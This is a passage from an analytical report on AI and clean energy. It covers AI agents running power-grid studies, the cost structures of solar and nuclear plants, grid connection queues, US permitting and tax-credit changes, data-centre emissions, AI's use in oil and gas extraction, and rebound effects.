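Most of the systems described so far do one thing, such as controlling a plasma or forecasting the wind. An optimist can fairly object that these narrow tools are a poor guide to what comes next, because they don't resemble the general agents that wrote proofs and software in 2026. Engineers have begun to test general agents on real engineering software, and the results partly support the objection.

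In September, Etingov and Biswas (2026) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* how they connected agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to PSS®E, a program that transmission planners use every day. In a single plain-English request, they asked an agent to load a public test model of the Texas grid, simulate ten seconds of operation with a short circuit that starts at five seconds and clears 0.3 seconds later, and save the voltage and frequency at ten generators. The agent did all of it and plotted the results when asked. It also checked a power plant's computer model against measurements from a real disturbance.

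Etingov and Biswas think such agents could greatly speed up planning studies, but they published no timings and did not repeat the runs systematically. They also point out that utilities treat their grid models as confidential, while the strongest AI models run on outside servers. A utility that wants to keep its data in-house may therefore have to use a weaker AI model.

Grid Agents, a company that sells an AI system for this work, released a larger test in November. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) gathers 519 tasks from eight published benchmarks. The tasks range from running a single power flow to turning a written requirement into a new optimisation problem. An answer earned full marks only if the record showed that the system had run the right study on the right network, which guards against lucky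 guesses.

| System | Average score | Tasks passed on networks with over 2,000 nodes (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio, the company's own product | 99.9% | 108 |
| Claude Code with public grid tools and playbooks (Power-Agent) | 99.4% | 106 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding agent | 99.4% | 90 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent | 85.4% | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol without tools | 40.8% | 0 |

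Unsurprisingly, the company ranked its own product first. The other results are more interesting because Codex and Claude Code were not built for grids, yet each could do most of the tasks, typically in about 22 seconds. The average slightly overstates Codex's performance because it gives equal weight to eight groups of very different sizes. Codex failed 23 of the 519 tasks, or about 4%, and 19 of those were on the largest networks.

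Claude Code and Power-Agent ran on the same underlying model, so the increase from 74 to 106 on large networks came from what the researchers had added. Power-Agent followed a playbook, a set of written instructions for carrying out a type of study, on 409 tasks. It used the specialised software on only 46, so the software wasn't the main reason for the increase. If that result holds elsewhere, a utility could improve a general agent a good deal by having an experienced engineer write down how the job is done.

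The bottom row shows why these agents don't replace the methods described earlier. Without a solver, the strongest model tested failed on a large grid. The agents succeed by choosing the right calculation, setting it up and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. Conventional software also helped when Huang and colleagues asked an agent to design the upgrades that a new project would need. In five studies, the agent cleared every overload on its own, but adding a conventional optimisation program cut the cost by 33% to 67%. On a 118-node test network, the cost of connecting a 700 MW project fell from $395 million to $166 million.

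So general agents can already do much of the routine calculation behind a connection study, which the narrow tools could not. But the networks in these tests had at most 9,241 nodes, while an operator's planning model may have tens of thousands. A real connection study also chains many of these tasks together. An agent that gets each step right 96% of the time would complete a 20-step study correctly less than half the time, unless something caught its errors. Grid operators will want to know how often errors go uncaught before they let an agent decide whether a power station can connect, and for now both research groups leave that decision to an engineer.

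## Would better technology be built faster?

After a grid operator approves a connection, the developer still has to buy equipment, borrow money, find land and win over the neighbours. If those steps determine how long projects take, better panels and reactors will reach the grid little sooner than today's would. Construction budgets and waiting times show how much those steps matter, as does how buyers responded when governments or oil markets suddenly changed prices.

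### What goes into the bill

The table breaks down the costs of building a solar farm and a large nuclear reactor in the United States. The solar figures are rounded estimates for a project costing about $1,470 per kilowatt (kW) of capacity. The nuclear figures start from a 2018 breakdown by MIT researchers for the AP1000, the reactor design at Vogtle, and add 7% interest over a ten-year build.

| Part of the cost | Solar farm | Nuclear plant |
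|---|---|---|
| Panels, or reactor and turbine equipment | 24% | 13% |
| Other equipment | 27% | Included in the next row |
| Labour, site works and engineering | 17% | 46% |
| Permits, land and the developer's own costs | 14% | 14%, including grid connection |
| Grid connection | 16% | Included in the row above |
| Interest during construction | 2% | 28% |

The nuclear shares add up to 101% because of rounding. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from 'inefficient' US grid queues* gives the average solar connection cost as $243 per kW, in data up to 2023. Solar developers usually rent their land, so they pay most of its cost later, at perhaps $6 per kW a year.

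When one part gets cheaper, the project's total cost falls by the percentage cut in that part's price multiplied by its share of the total. If AI made panels free, this solar farm would cost 24% less, while free reactor and turbine equipment would cut the nuclear plant's cost by only 13%.

More than half of the saving on panels could be had without any new discovery. In 2025, panels cost about 27 cents a watt in the United States and about 10 cents on the world market, a gap due mainly to American tariffs and import restrictions. At the world price, the farm would cost 15% less.

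The limit is looser for a panel that is better as well as cheaper. If a new material raised a panel's efficiency from 23% to 30%, a solar farm of the same capacity would need 23% less panel area, and so less steel, cable, labour and land. If $550 per kW of the non-panel cost depends on area, that would save about $130 per kW, or 9% of the total cost, on top of any cut in the price of panels. Perovskite research aims at this kind of gain, which makes it more valuable than a search for a cheaper version of today's panel.

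Building reactors faster would save the most money. Finishing a plant in five years instead of ten would cut its total cost by 17%, more than getting the reactor and turbine for free. Chinese companies typically take five or six years. AI could help American builders with drawings and schedules, but Chinese builders reached that speed by repeating similar designs with crews that had just finished the previous plant.

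### The price of money

Interest matters even more after construction. A solar farm has no fuel bill, so its owner pays for nearly everything at the start and then needs decades of sales to repay lenders and investors. If they want 7% a year over 30 years, electricity from the farm in the table costs about $63 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and half of that is their return.

The IEA has found that capital for clean energy costs at least twice as much in emerging economies, excluding China, as in rich ones, partly because currencies may lose value and state utilities may not pay their bills.

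A solar farm in a sunny country that costs $800 per kW, including $130 for panels, produces power at about $34 per MWh if capital costs 5%, and $59 if it costs 12%. Free panels would reduce the $59 to $50, still far above $34. On similar assumptions, the same increase in the cost of capital makes power from a gas plant only about a sixth more expensive, because most of the cost is fuel. Expensive capital therefore pushes poorer countries towards fossil fuels even where the sun is strong.

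AI might slightly lower the return investors require by predicting a site's output better or spotting construction risks early. The larger risk is that the customer won't pay, and a loan guarantee from a development bank protects against that.

### Five years in the queue

A solar farm takes a year or two to build, but in the United States it usually waits longer than that to connect to the grid. Projects totaling 2,061 gigawatts were waiting in interconnection queues at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures. That is more than the combined capacity of all the power plants now running in the country.

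Most of these projects will never be built. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that joined the queues between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. At that rate, only about 270 GW of the 2,061 GW would be built.

The median wait for a grid connection rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry group. Waits have started to fall. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 years for those that began in 2025. Developers who abandon projects are also doing so sooner, after a median of 21 months instead of 35. Interconnection.fyi, a data company, credits Order 2023, a federal rule that made grid operators study projects in groups instead of one by one.

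More than three years of the five-year wait typically pass before a developer signs a connection agreement, and much of that time goes on studies that AI agents can already partly run. If better software cut the wait by two years, that would be a bigger gain than most laboratory discoveries could offer. But over 40% of capacity drops out even after signing, and Berkeley Lab points out that projects also need landowners, permits, buyers, suppliers and lenders.

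Texas's grid operator connects a new plant without first making the developer pay for every upgrade the wider network might need, and cuts the plant's output when the lines are full. The state connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country, according to a summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which was promoting a bill to copy the approach elsewhere. Developers accept the risk of selling less power in exchange for an earlier start.

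### Lines, transformers and turbines

King, Bower and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, a Rhodium Group analysis, that a high-voltage line between American states takes ten years on average, if it is built at all. The years 2021 to 2024 were the four slowest for construction since at least 2010. The SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, spent 17 years in development before construction began in 2023.

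Writing speed explains little of this. In Rhodium's sample of 88 projects, the most detailed kind of federal environmental review takes a median of 34 months for a power line and 15 for a pipeline, though both need the same type of document under the same law. Pipeline companies can get one federal approval for an interstate route, along with the right to buy land from unwilling owners, while a power line generally needs the consent of each state it crosses. Length may also explain some of the gap, since King and colleagues note that longer lines tend to have longer reviews. An AI that finished the whole review overnight would still save less than three of the ten years.

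Germany changed its rules, and in 2025 its grid regulator approved 45% more kilometres of high-voltage line than in 2024.

Equipment is also in short supply. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited about two and a half years for a large power transformer. Workers still wind many of these by hand, to a different design for each customer, so standard designs and robots could speed up production. Manufacturers have also been wary of expanding because demand has collapsed before.

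Gas plants face a shortage of turbines. GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the market, expected to end 2025 with around 80 GW of orders and reservations and planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026, which amounts to about four years of production. In *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, Enverus expects smaller engines, fuel cells and upgrades to existing plants to benefit until turbine supplies recover, and notes that gas additions in 2026 are low compared with renewables. The turbine backlog is one of the few bottlenecks that help clean energy, since a company that needs power in 2028 can get batteries and solar panels sooner than turbines.

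### Replacing what already stands

Even a technology that wins every sale changes emissions slowly, because existing equipment stays in use until its owner replaces it. If power stations last 40 years, their ages are spread evenly and owners replace them only when they wear out, 2.5% (1 ÷ 40) come up for replacement each year. The table shows how long it would take for half of each kind of equipment to become clean if every replacement from January 2027 were clean.

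| Equipment | Typical life | Replaced each year | Half is clean by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15 years | 6.7% | Mid-2034 |
| Gas boilers | 20 years | 5% | Start of 2037 |
| Power stations | 40 years | 2.5% | Start of 2047 |

Real coal plants would probably go more slowly at first, because China's are on average only about 15 years old.

Growing demand adds to the task. The world used roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and demand rose by about 3%, or 960 TWh. Fossil plants made a little under 60% of the total, so retiring 2.5% of them would remove another 460 TWh. Covering both would take around 1,400 TWh of new clean generation a year. In 2025 clean sources added slightly more than the growth in demand, so perhaps 1,000 TWh, of which solar supplied 600, according to IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Clean construction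 would need to be about 40% faster, a large increase but within reach of an industry growing as quickly as solar.

The same arithmetic is a good reason for optimists to hurry. Each year that buyers lack an affordable clean option, they replace another 2.5% of power stations with plants that may burn fuel for 40 years. A discovery made five years earlier could therefore keep about an eighth of power stations from being replaced this way. Replacing more than 2.5% a year would mean scrapping working plants, which owners would do only if clean power cost less than running those plants or the government ordered it.

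### What repealing the tax credits did

A recent change in US tax credits was close to an experiment on price. Solar developers had been able to claim a federal credit worth 30% of a project's cost. In July 2025, Congress passed H.R. 1, a budget law that limited the wind and solar credits to projects that start construction by July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027.

For the solar farm in the cost table, the credit was worth about $440 per kW, while the panels cost $350 per kW. Even if AI made the panels free, the savings would not make up for the end of the credit.

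The first effects are visible in the queues. S&P Global (2026) found that stand-alone solar in the queues fell by 22% in the year to June 2026, more than any other technology. Renewables and storage still made up 83% of the queue, but their share fell for a second year, which S&P attributes to the law and a surge in gas proposals. Gas capacity in the queues has grown by 66% since the end of 2024, to 305 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi. Offshore wind, which also faced direct opposition from the Trump administration, is down to 6.9 GW.

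These numbers overstate the effect of the repeal. Withdrawals were heaviest in the second half of 2025, and Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes them only partly to the tax changes, because large groups of projects in the Midwest and the central plains had also reached deadlines to commit money or withdraw. In May 2026, PJM removed 43 GW of old applications that developers had not refiled under its new process. Data centres would have increased demand for gas plants even without the repeal.

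Car buyers responded faster when the federal credit of up to $7,500 for a new electric car ended on 30 September 2025. Americans bought about 440,000 electric cars in the three months before that date and about 235,000 in the three months after, Cox Automotive estimates. Much of this swing came from people buying early. Sales across the two quarters were only about 5% lower than in the second half of 2024, though they had been growing until then.

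So far the repeal has changed plans more than construction, because the projects now starting up joined the queues years ago. Its full effect will come after 2027.

### A permitting law, signed on 3 December

Congress then moved the other way on permits. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) passed the Senate 62 to 33 in November and the House 249 to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it two days later.

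The law limits the scope and length of environmental reviews, makes it harder for an administration to revoke a permit it has issued, and gives federal regulators more power to approve lines between states, according to Axios' *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026), which described the Senate's version. It also cuts the time opponents have to sue over a project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects to 150 days* (2026).

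Josh Harder, a Democratic congressman from California, told DiGangi (2026), in *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*, that the rules for sharing the cost of new lines are "by far probably the most important part of this bill". A line from Kansas to Indiana crosses Missouri, whose residents have to look at it and may get little of the power. Someone has to decide who pays, and software can't resolve that disagreement.

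King and colleagues modelled the version that senators introduced in September. They project that it would nearly triple the recent rate of building lines between regions and add 17 to 249 GW of clean capacity by 2040. American greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 would be 5 to 148 million tonnes lower. Even the upper figure is less than 0.4% of the world's present fossil emissions. The law would also raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8% to 15%.

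The range is wide because the scenarios differ in gas prices, the cost of renewables and economic growth. That probably means the same permits lead to far more clean power when clean technology is cheap. In this model, better technology and better rules each appear to increase the other's value, though optimists and sceptics tend to argue as if only one of them could deserve the credit.

Environmental groups disagree about whether the law was worth having, though St. John (2026) writes in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that both sides see the lack of high-voltage lines as the chief barrier to solar, wind and storage. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which sought changes to the bill and got few of them, also finds modest emissions benefits. But its *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) warns that other models leave out tariffs and the administration's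 deliberate obstruction of permits, mainly for wind. House Democratic leaders complained that nothing in the law guarantees low-carbon projects will go ahead, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

They have recent reason to worry. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete and had all its permits. A judge let construction resume a month later. The new limits on revoking permits address cases like this if officials obey them.

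### A target that fell with the pact in Antalya

The UN's COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without agreement on its main political text, the "Antalya pact". Das (2026) reports in *COP31* that a late draft included an ambition to raise electricity's share of the energy consumers use to 35% by 2035.

Few countries objected to that number, but the pact collapsed for other reasons. In *COP31*, Evans, Dunne and colleagues (2026) write that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, and that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) put most of the blame on the EU and note that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. They write for Third World Network,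 which generally takes the side of developing countries.

About 80 countries signed up to the 35% target outside the formal talks, but the current path falls far short of it. Electricity now supplies about 21% of final energy. In 2025 electricity demand grew by about 3% and total energy demand by 1.3%, so electricity's share grew by about 1.7% in relative terms. Ten years at that rate would bring the share to about 25%. To reach 35% in that time, the share would need to grow by 5.2% a year, three times as fast.

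The talks' failure is weak evidence that politics holds back deployment, because even a target agreed by every country would have been voluntary. The finance questions the talks left unsettled may matter more, because the cost of capital makes up much of the cost of solar power in poorer countries.

### Where price ran ahead of policy

China is the optimists' favourite example. In 2024 it installed 277 GW of solar, more than the United States had built in its entire history, and passed its 2030 target for wind and solar. The IEA reports that China's emissions fell in 2025 as renewables reduced coal use in its power stations.

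China's rapid solar growth depended on government support as well as low costs. State-owned companies built much of the capacity with cheap loans from state banks, and the government planned long-distance lines to carry the power. In 2025 the government announced that solar projects connected after 1 June would not get guaranteed prices. Developers installed 93 GW in May and 14 GW in June, although panels cost the same in both months.

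Pakistan is the better test because its government did not plan the scale of its solar boom. The country imported 17 GW of panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of all the power stations on its grid. Electricity prices had more than doubled in about three years, partly because lenders required the government to cut subsidies. The government also helped by leaving imported panels untaxed and paying well for surplus solar power.

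Rooftop solar in Pakistan avoids nearly every obstacle that delays an American solar farm. A textile mill or a farmer pays cash, puts the panels on a roof or beside a well, and needs no new power line and often no grid connection at all. Cheap panels from China also helped solar spread. This is strong evidence for Amodei's view that people readily adopt what they can choose for themselves.

The boom has had costs. Pakistan's utilities still owe fixed payments to power stations that now sell less electricity, and they recover the money from customers who can't afford panels. The government put a 10% sales tax on imported panels in 2025. When a technology spreads faster than the grid can adapt, its growth tends to depend on politics again.

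Forecasters have often underestimated this kind of growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has consistently predicted too little solar (Hannam, 2026, *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*). It now expects 3,600 gigawatts (GW) of new solar between 2026 and 2031, which *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) attributes to low costs and strong policy support. For all renewables, *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* (Industrial Info Resources) gives a projection of about 4,770 GW over the same six years, or roughly 800 GW a year. The International Renewable Energy Agency says the world needs 1,200 GW a year to meet the targets that countries set at COP28 in 2023 (Casey, 2026, *IRENA*). If forecasts are still too low by as much as they used to be, the world may come close to that rate without help from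 AI.

### The Hormuz crisis as a test

The closure of the strait of Hormuz raised the price of fossil fuels much as a carbon tax would, though no government intended it as climate policy. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas.

An example shows how strong such a push can be. A petrol car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres costs $8.40 to drive that distance when petrol is $1.20 a litre. An electric car uses about 18 kilowatt-hours, which cost $3.60 at 20 cents each. Over 12,000 kilometres a year the electric car saves $576, so a buyer who paid $3,000 extra for it recovers the money in about five years. If petrol rises by half, to $1.80, the buyer saves $1,080 a year and recovers the money in less than three years. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the extra 60 cents works like a carbon price of about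 $260 a tonne, more than any country charged in 2025.

Carbon Brief's December analysis found that the shock was speeding up electrification. Yet fossil emissions dipped only slightly this year, and coal use rose. Both facts fit the slow replacement of long-lived equipment. Drivers can cut a few trips immediately, but only about one car in fifteen comes up for replacement each year, and an importer short of gas can burn more coal in a plant it already has.

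Buyers also have to believe that high prices will last. According to the headline of IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the shock's "duration will determine the scale of the change". A driver who expects cheap petrol again next year gains little from switching. Renewable additions are expected to dip in 2026 and surge afterwards.

France's response to the 1973 oil shock shows how much a government can do when it decides a danger is permanent. France had little oil or coal, so it launched a nuclear programme in 1974 to avoid depending on imported oil. By around 1990, it got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors, without having had a climate target. But a state-owned utility built standard designs on a national plan, so this example supports people who think politics sets the pace at least as well as it supports optimists.

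### What AI could loosen itself

Several of the obstacles involve work that AI can do. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have assembled a large collection of past environmental reviews, partly to train AI tools that help agencies write new ones. But drafting is only one stage of a review, and someone still has to do fieldwork such as surveying birds through a nesting season.

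AI could also design sites that need less steel and cable. AES, an American power company, said in 2024 that its Maximo robot could install solar panels in half the time and at half the cost of a human crew.

If such tools halved the labour cost of the solar farm in the table, took 10% off the cost of its other equipment and cut spending on permits and development by a third, the total cost would fall by about 16%. That is two thirds of what free panels would save, and better chemistry couldn't produce these savings. If robots one day did nearly all the work, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, neither labour nor the time it takes to make transformers and turbines would still be a limit.

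The tools do much less where people have to agree. By the end of 2023, researchers at Columbia University had counted 395 local restrictions on wind, solar and other renewable projects across 41 American states. Since 2010, a company has been trying to build the Grain Belt Express, a line meant to carry wind power from Kansas across Missouri and Illinois to Indiana. Farmers in its path understand the proposal and still oppose it. Several tribal groups opposed the new permitting law because they feared losing their say over historic sites. If AI also helps opponents prepare their objections faster, they will find it easier to meet the 150-day limit on lawsuits.

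Better technology can help with local consent in one way, by leaving developers more money to share. A 100-megawatt solar farm generates about 219,000 MWh a year. If new panels cut the cost by $5 per MWh and the developer gave all the savings to the nearest thousand households, each would get about $1,100 a year. Some towns would accept, but others would still vote against the solar farm.

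## Would emissions fall once all of AI's effects are counted?

AI may help developers build clean energy faster, but it also raises emissions in other ways. Data centres burn gas, oil companies use AI to find and pump more oil, and if AI makes the world richer, people will buy more of almost everything. Most estimates of AI's emissions savings leave out at least one of these effects.

### What data centres emit

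Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity use. Consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at data centres built for AI. The IEA projects that emissions from all data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, which is about 2% of the power sector's emissions that year and less than 1% of today's fossil emissions.

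Estimates of data-centre emissions in the United States vary widely. The 400 largest American data centres emitted more than 25 million tonnes between May 2024 and April 2025, more than Denmark did in a year, according to PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026). The energy analyst Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, warns that American data centres now in the pipeline could add up to 662 million tons a year, nearly twice the IEA's projection for the whole world. That is an upper limit, and developers will probably never build much of the pipeline.

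Some data-centre developers avoid the long wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. By October 2026 they had proposed more than 115 gigawatts (GW) of these, according to a count by the data firm Cleanview cited in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centres by 2030. Turbines are scarce, and satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects. Because off-grid plants have no backup from the grid, their owners must also build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centres need.

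If such plants ran at 60% of capacity and emitted 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh), each gigawatt would emit about 2.4 million tonnes a year, so 27 GW would emit about 64 million tonnes and 115 GW about 270 million. The IEA's projection therefore depends heavily on how many of these proposals fail.

Technology companies report that their own emissions are rising. Besides the increase at Google, Microsoft's emissions grew by 23% and Meta's by roughly 60% between 2020 and 2024. All three say they buy as much renewable electricity in a year as they use, so much of the increase comes from making chips and servers and constructing buildings. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* projects that manufacturing and construction will account for nearly half of AI's emissions by 2030.

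Matching electricity use with clean power purchases over a year also hides some fossil power. A data centre whose owner buys enough solar power to cover its annual use still draws on gas plants after sunset. Buying power from an existing plant does even less to cut emissions. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a technology company that claimed its data centre would run on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant generates no more than before, so other customers must get their electricity elsewhere, mostly from coal and gas.

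### Data centres as customers for clean power

Nordhaus argues that this demand could speed up clean power, as earlier surges in electricity use did. Whether he is right depends on the technology.

Data centres are too small a market to make much difference to solar power. Their electricity consumption should grow by about 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. If renewables meet half of that growth, as the IEA has projected, data centres will increase demand for renewable power by about 46 TWh each year. Solar generation alone grew by 600 TWh in 2025.

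Younger technologies could gain much more. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner is restarting, and Google buys power from a new kind of geothermal plant in Nevada. The IEA reports that a data-centre operator recently signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record. If a geothermal company has built 100 megawatts and data centres order another 700, its cumulative production would double three times, which would cut costs by 39% at a 15% learning rate.

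The same demand also pays for gas. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. The IEA studied share prices to see which energy companies investors expect to benefit from AI, and found no general gain across the sector. The companies whose value has become more closely linked to AI include some nuclear firms and energy start-ups, but also gas turbine makers.

The Climate Leadership Council's *The Optimist's Case on AI and Climate* adds that data centres will be built somewhere, and the alternatives to the United States include China, India and Malaysia, which rely heavily on coal. This is a reasonable argument against blocking a data centre on a fairly clean grid, but a weaker defence of one that runs entirely on its own gas plant, since its owner could also have chosen a cleaner site.

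Data centres may also make clean power less popular. Haq, who runs the advocacy group CleanEcon, writes that a growing number of American communities are opposing solar farms, wind farms and power lines because they fear the electricity will go to data centres instead of local residents.

### When more clean power brings more gas

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, use a simple model to ask when AI's growth and clean power help each other. A policymaker first decides how much clean power to make available to an AI developer. The developer then chooses how capable a system to build, and buys fossil power for whatever the clean supply doesn't cover. In the model,

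value of the system = θ × x^λ

energy it needs = k × x^(1+α)

Here x is the system's capability, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods can achieve. A system with x = 1 is worth θ and needs k units of energy. The exponent λ determines how fast value grows with capability, and 1+α determines how fast energy use grows.

The outcome depends on whether, as systems become more capable, their value grows at least as fast as their energy use. Suppose a frontier system is worth 600 and needs 100 units of energy, λ is 2 and α is 0. A system half as capable needs half the energy but is worth only a quarter as much, so the developer has a strong reason to build the best system or none. Clean power costs 4 per unit and gas power 8, or 11 with a carbon price.

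| Clean power available | Developer's choice with gas at 8 | Developer's choice with gas at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units | Builds nothing | Builds nothing |
| 60 units | Frontier system, using 40 units of gas power | Builds nothing |
| 70 units | Frontier system, using 30 units of gas power | Smaller system, using no gas power |
| 100 units | Frontier system, using no gas power | Frontier system, using no gas power |

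With gas at 8, raising the clean supply from 40 units to 60 causes the developer to burn gas it would not otherwise have burned. The extra clean power makes the whole project profitable, including the part that runs on gas. A carbon price prevents this in the example, but at 60 units it does so by stopping the whole project.

If an AI system's value grows more slowly than its energy use, the developer settles for a moderately sized system. Extra clean power then mostly replaces gas, as advocates of clean data centres hope. Gui and Dai think that near today's frontier, value may be growing at least as fast as energy use. Companies' willingness to build their own gas plants also suggests that energy costs don't restrain them much.

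They also describe an "adaptation trap". As the climate gets worse, AI that forecasts floods or helps with disasters becomes more valuable, so the policymaker has more reason to support frontier AI even if it runs partly on gas. AI that makes renewables cheaper can deepen the trap unless renewables become cheap enough to meet all of AI's energy demand.

The model covers a single period and assumes that fossil power is always available, though buyers wait years for gas turbines. It also leaves out the learning effect that Nordhaus's argument relies on.

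### Cheaper oil and gas

Oil companies have used machine learning for decades to read seismic surveys, choose drilling sites and guide the drill. *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* (Inside Climate News) cites Boston Consulting Group figures showing that AI can process a three-dimensional survey in about two weeks, a job that used to take a year. *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* (IET) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cut the cost of drilling new American wells by roughly 30%.

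The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks AI could give companies access to another 470 billion barrels of oil in existing fields. Burning all of it would release about 200 GtCO2, more than the 150 GtCO2 left in the carbon budget for 1.5°C. But much of this oil would replace oil from more expensive fields, so the extra emissions would be smaller than 200 GtCO2.

Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev tried to estimate AI's net effect on emissions in a study published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. The Alpines left Microsoft in 2024 over its work for oil companies and now run a campaign against what they call enabled emissions. Chepeliev, an economist at Purdue University, works on the model of the world economy used in the study.

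The team converted reports and forecasts of what AI does for fossil fuel and renewable energy companies into productivity gains. A 5% gain, for instance, lets a company produce 5% more with the same workers and equipment. The model then calculates how prices change, how much more energy people buy and which sources lose customers. The researchers ran 64 scenarios, with AI use ranging from none to heavy in each industry, and adjusted them to match the IEA's projections for 2035.

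Global emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 GtCO2 a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of energy emissions in 2024, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*. That is 3.3 to 13.3 times the IEA's estimate of data centres' current emissions. Holly Alpine said in Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI gave fossil fuel producers no gain. To keep emissions level, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas.

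This is largely because fossil fuels supply much more energy than renewables. If a country gets 80 units of energy from fossil fuels and 16 from renewables, and AI raises the output of both by 5%, the country gains four units of fossil energy but only 0.8 units of renewable energy. The imbalance should shrink as renewables grow, so the result applies better to the near future than to the middle of the century.

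If all 1.8 GtCO2 at the top of the range came from oil, people would have to burn about 11 million more barrels a day, over a tenth of what the world uses now. The study also relies partly on oil companies' own reports of what AI has done for them. Joshi found the evidence for AI's emissions savings weak for similar reasons, and the same caution should apply here.

Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Wired that its conclusions seem solid and called it a credible attempt at a question nobody can yet answer for sure, according to Grist's *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions*.

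The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil lobby group, told Axios that the industry is producing more energy while reducing its emissions. That may be true of leaks and flaring at the wells, but most of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning it. Microsoft said it wants to balance current energy needs with the innovation needed for the future.

Others doubt that Microsoft's work for oil producers matters much. Brian Janous, a former Microsoft colleague of Holly Alpine's who now develops data centres, expects clean technology to win anyway and would rather focus on helping it. In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with Alpine and Chepeliev, the energy journalist David Roberts raised the objection that other companies would step in if Microsoft stopped serving oil producers. If so, Microsoft's choice makes little difference,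 but the emissions are just as large.

### Driverless cars and the rebound effect

Economists measure rebound as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Driverless cars are one example, because AI could make car travel both more efficient and more tempting. Suppose the people of a city travel 70 million kilometres a month by car and 30 million by bus and train. Cars emit 160 grams of CO2 per passenger-kilometre, while buses and trains emit 40, for a monthly total of 12,400 tonnes. Driverless cars drive more smoothly and use 10% less fuel, which should save 1,120 tonnes a month.

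But passengers can now sleep or work on the way, so 10 million kilometres of travel shift from buses and trains to cars. Total emissions are then 12,320 tonnes, which leaves only 80 tonnes of the saving, a rebound of about 93%. If easier travel also leads people to make 10 million kilometres of new car trips, emissions rise to 13,760 tonnes, 11% more than before AI. Economists call a rebound above 100%, as in this case, backfire.

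In a 2018 experiment by Mustapha Harb and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area got a free chauffeur for a week to imitate owning a self-driving car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%. A week with a free driver probably exaggerates the effect, and 13 people are too few to represent a city. But in the example above, a 29% increase in car travel is enough to turn the saving into a loss.

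The IEA's warning about driverless cars applies less if the cars are electric, because their emissions fall as the grid gets cleaner. Many driverless taxis are already electric.

AI itself shows a similar pattern. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet data centres use more electricity every year. People are using AI more, and video generation and agents can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

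Savings can also cause emissions when people spend them. When John Sterman, who studies complex systems at MIT, asks executives what they would do with the money an electric car saves them, they often mention buying more things or taking the family to Disney World, Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*. Sterman points out that the trip can cause more emissions than the car avoids. Ordinary spending has a smaller effect. The world emits about a third of a kilogram of CO2 per dollar of output, so a driver who saves $576 a year, as in the earlier example, and spends it on an average mix of goods causes about 190 kilograms of emissions, while driving electric on an average grid avoids roughly 960.

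### A larger economy

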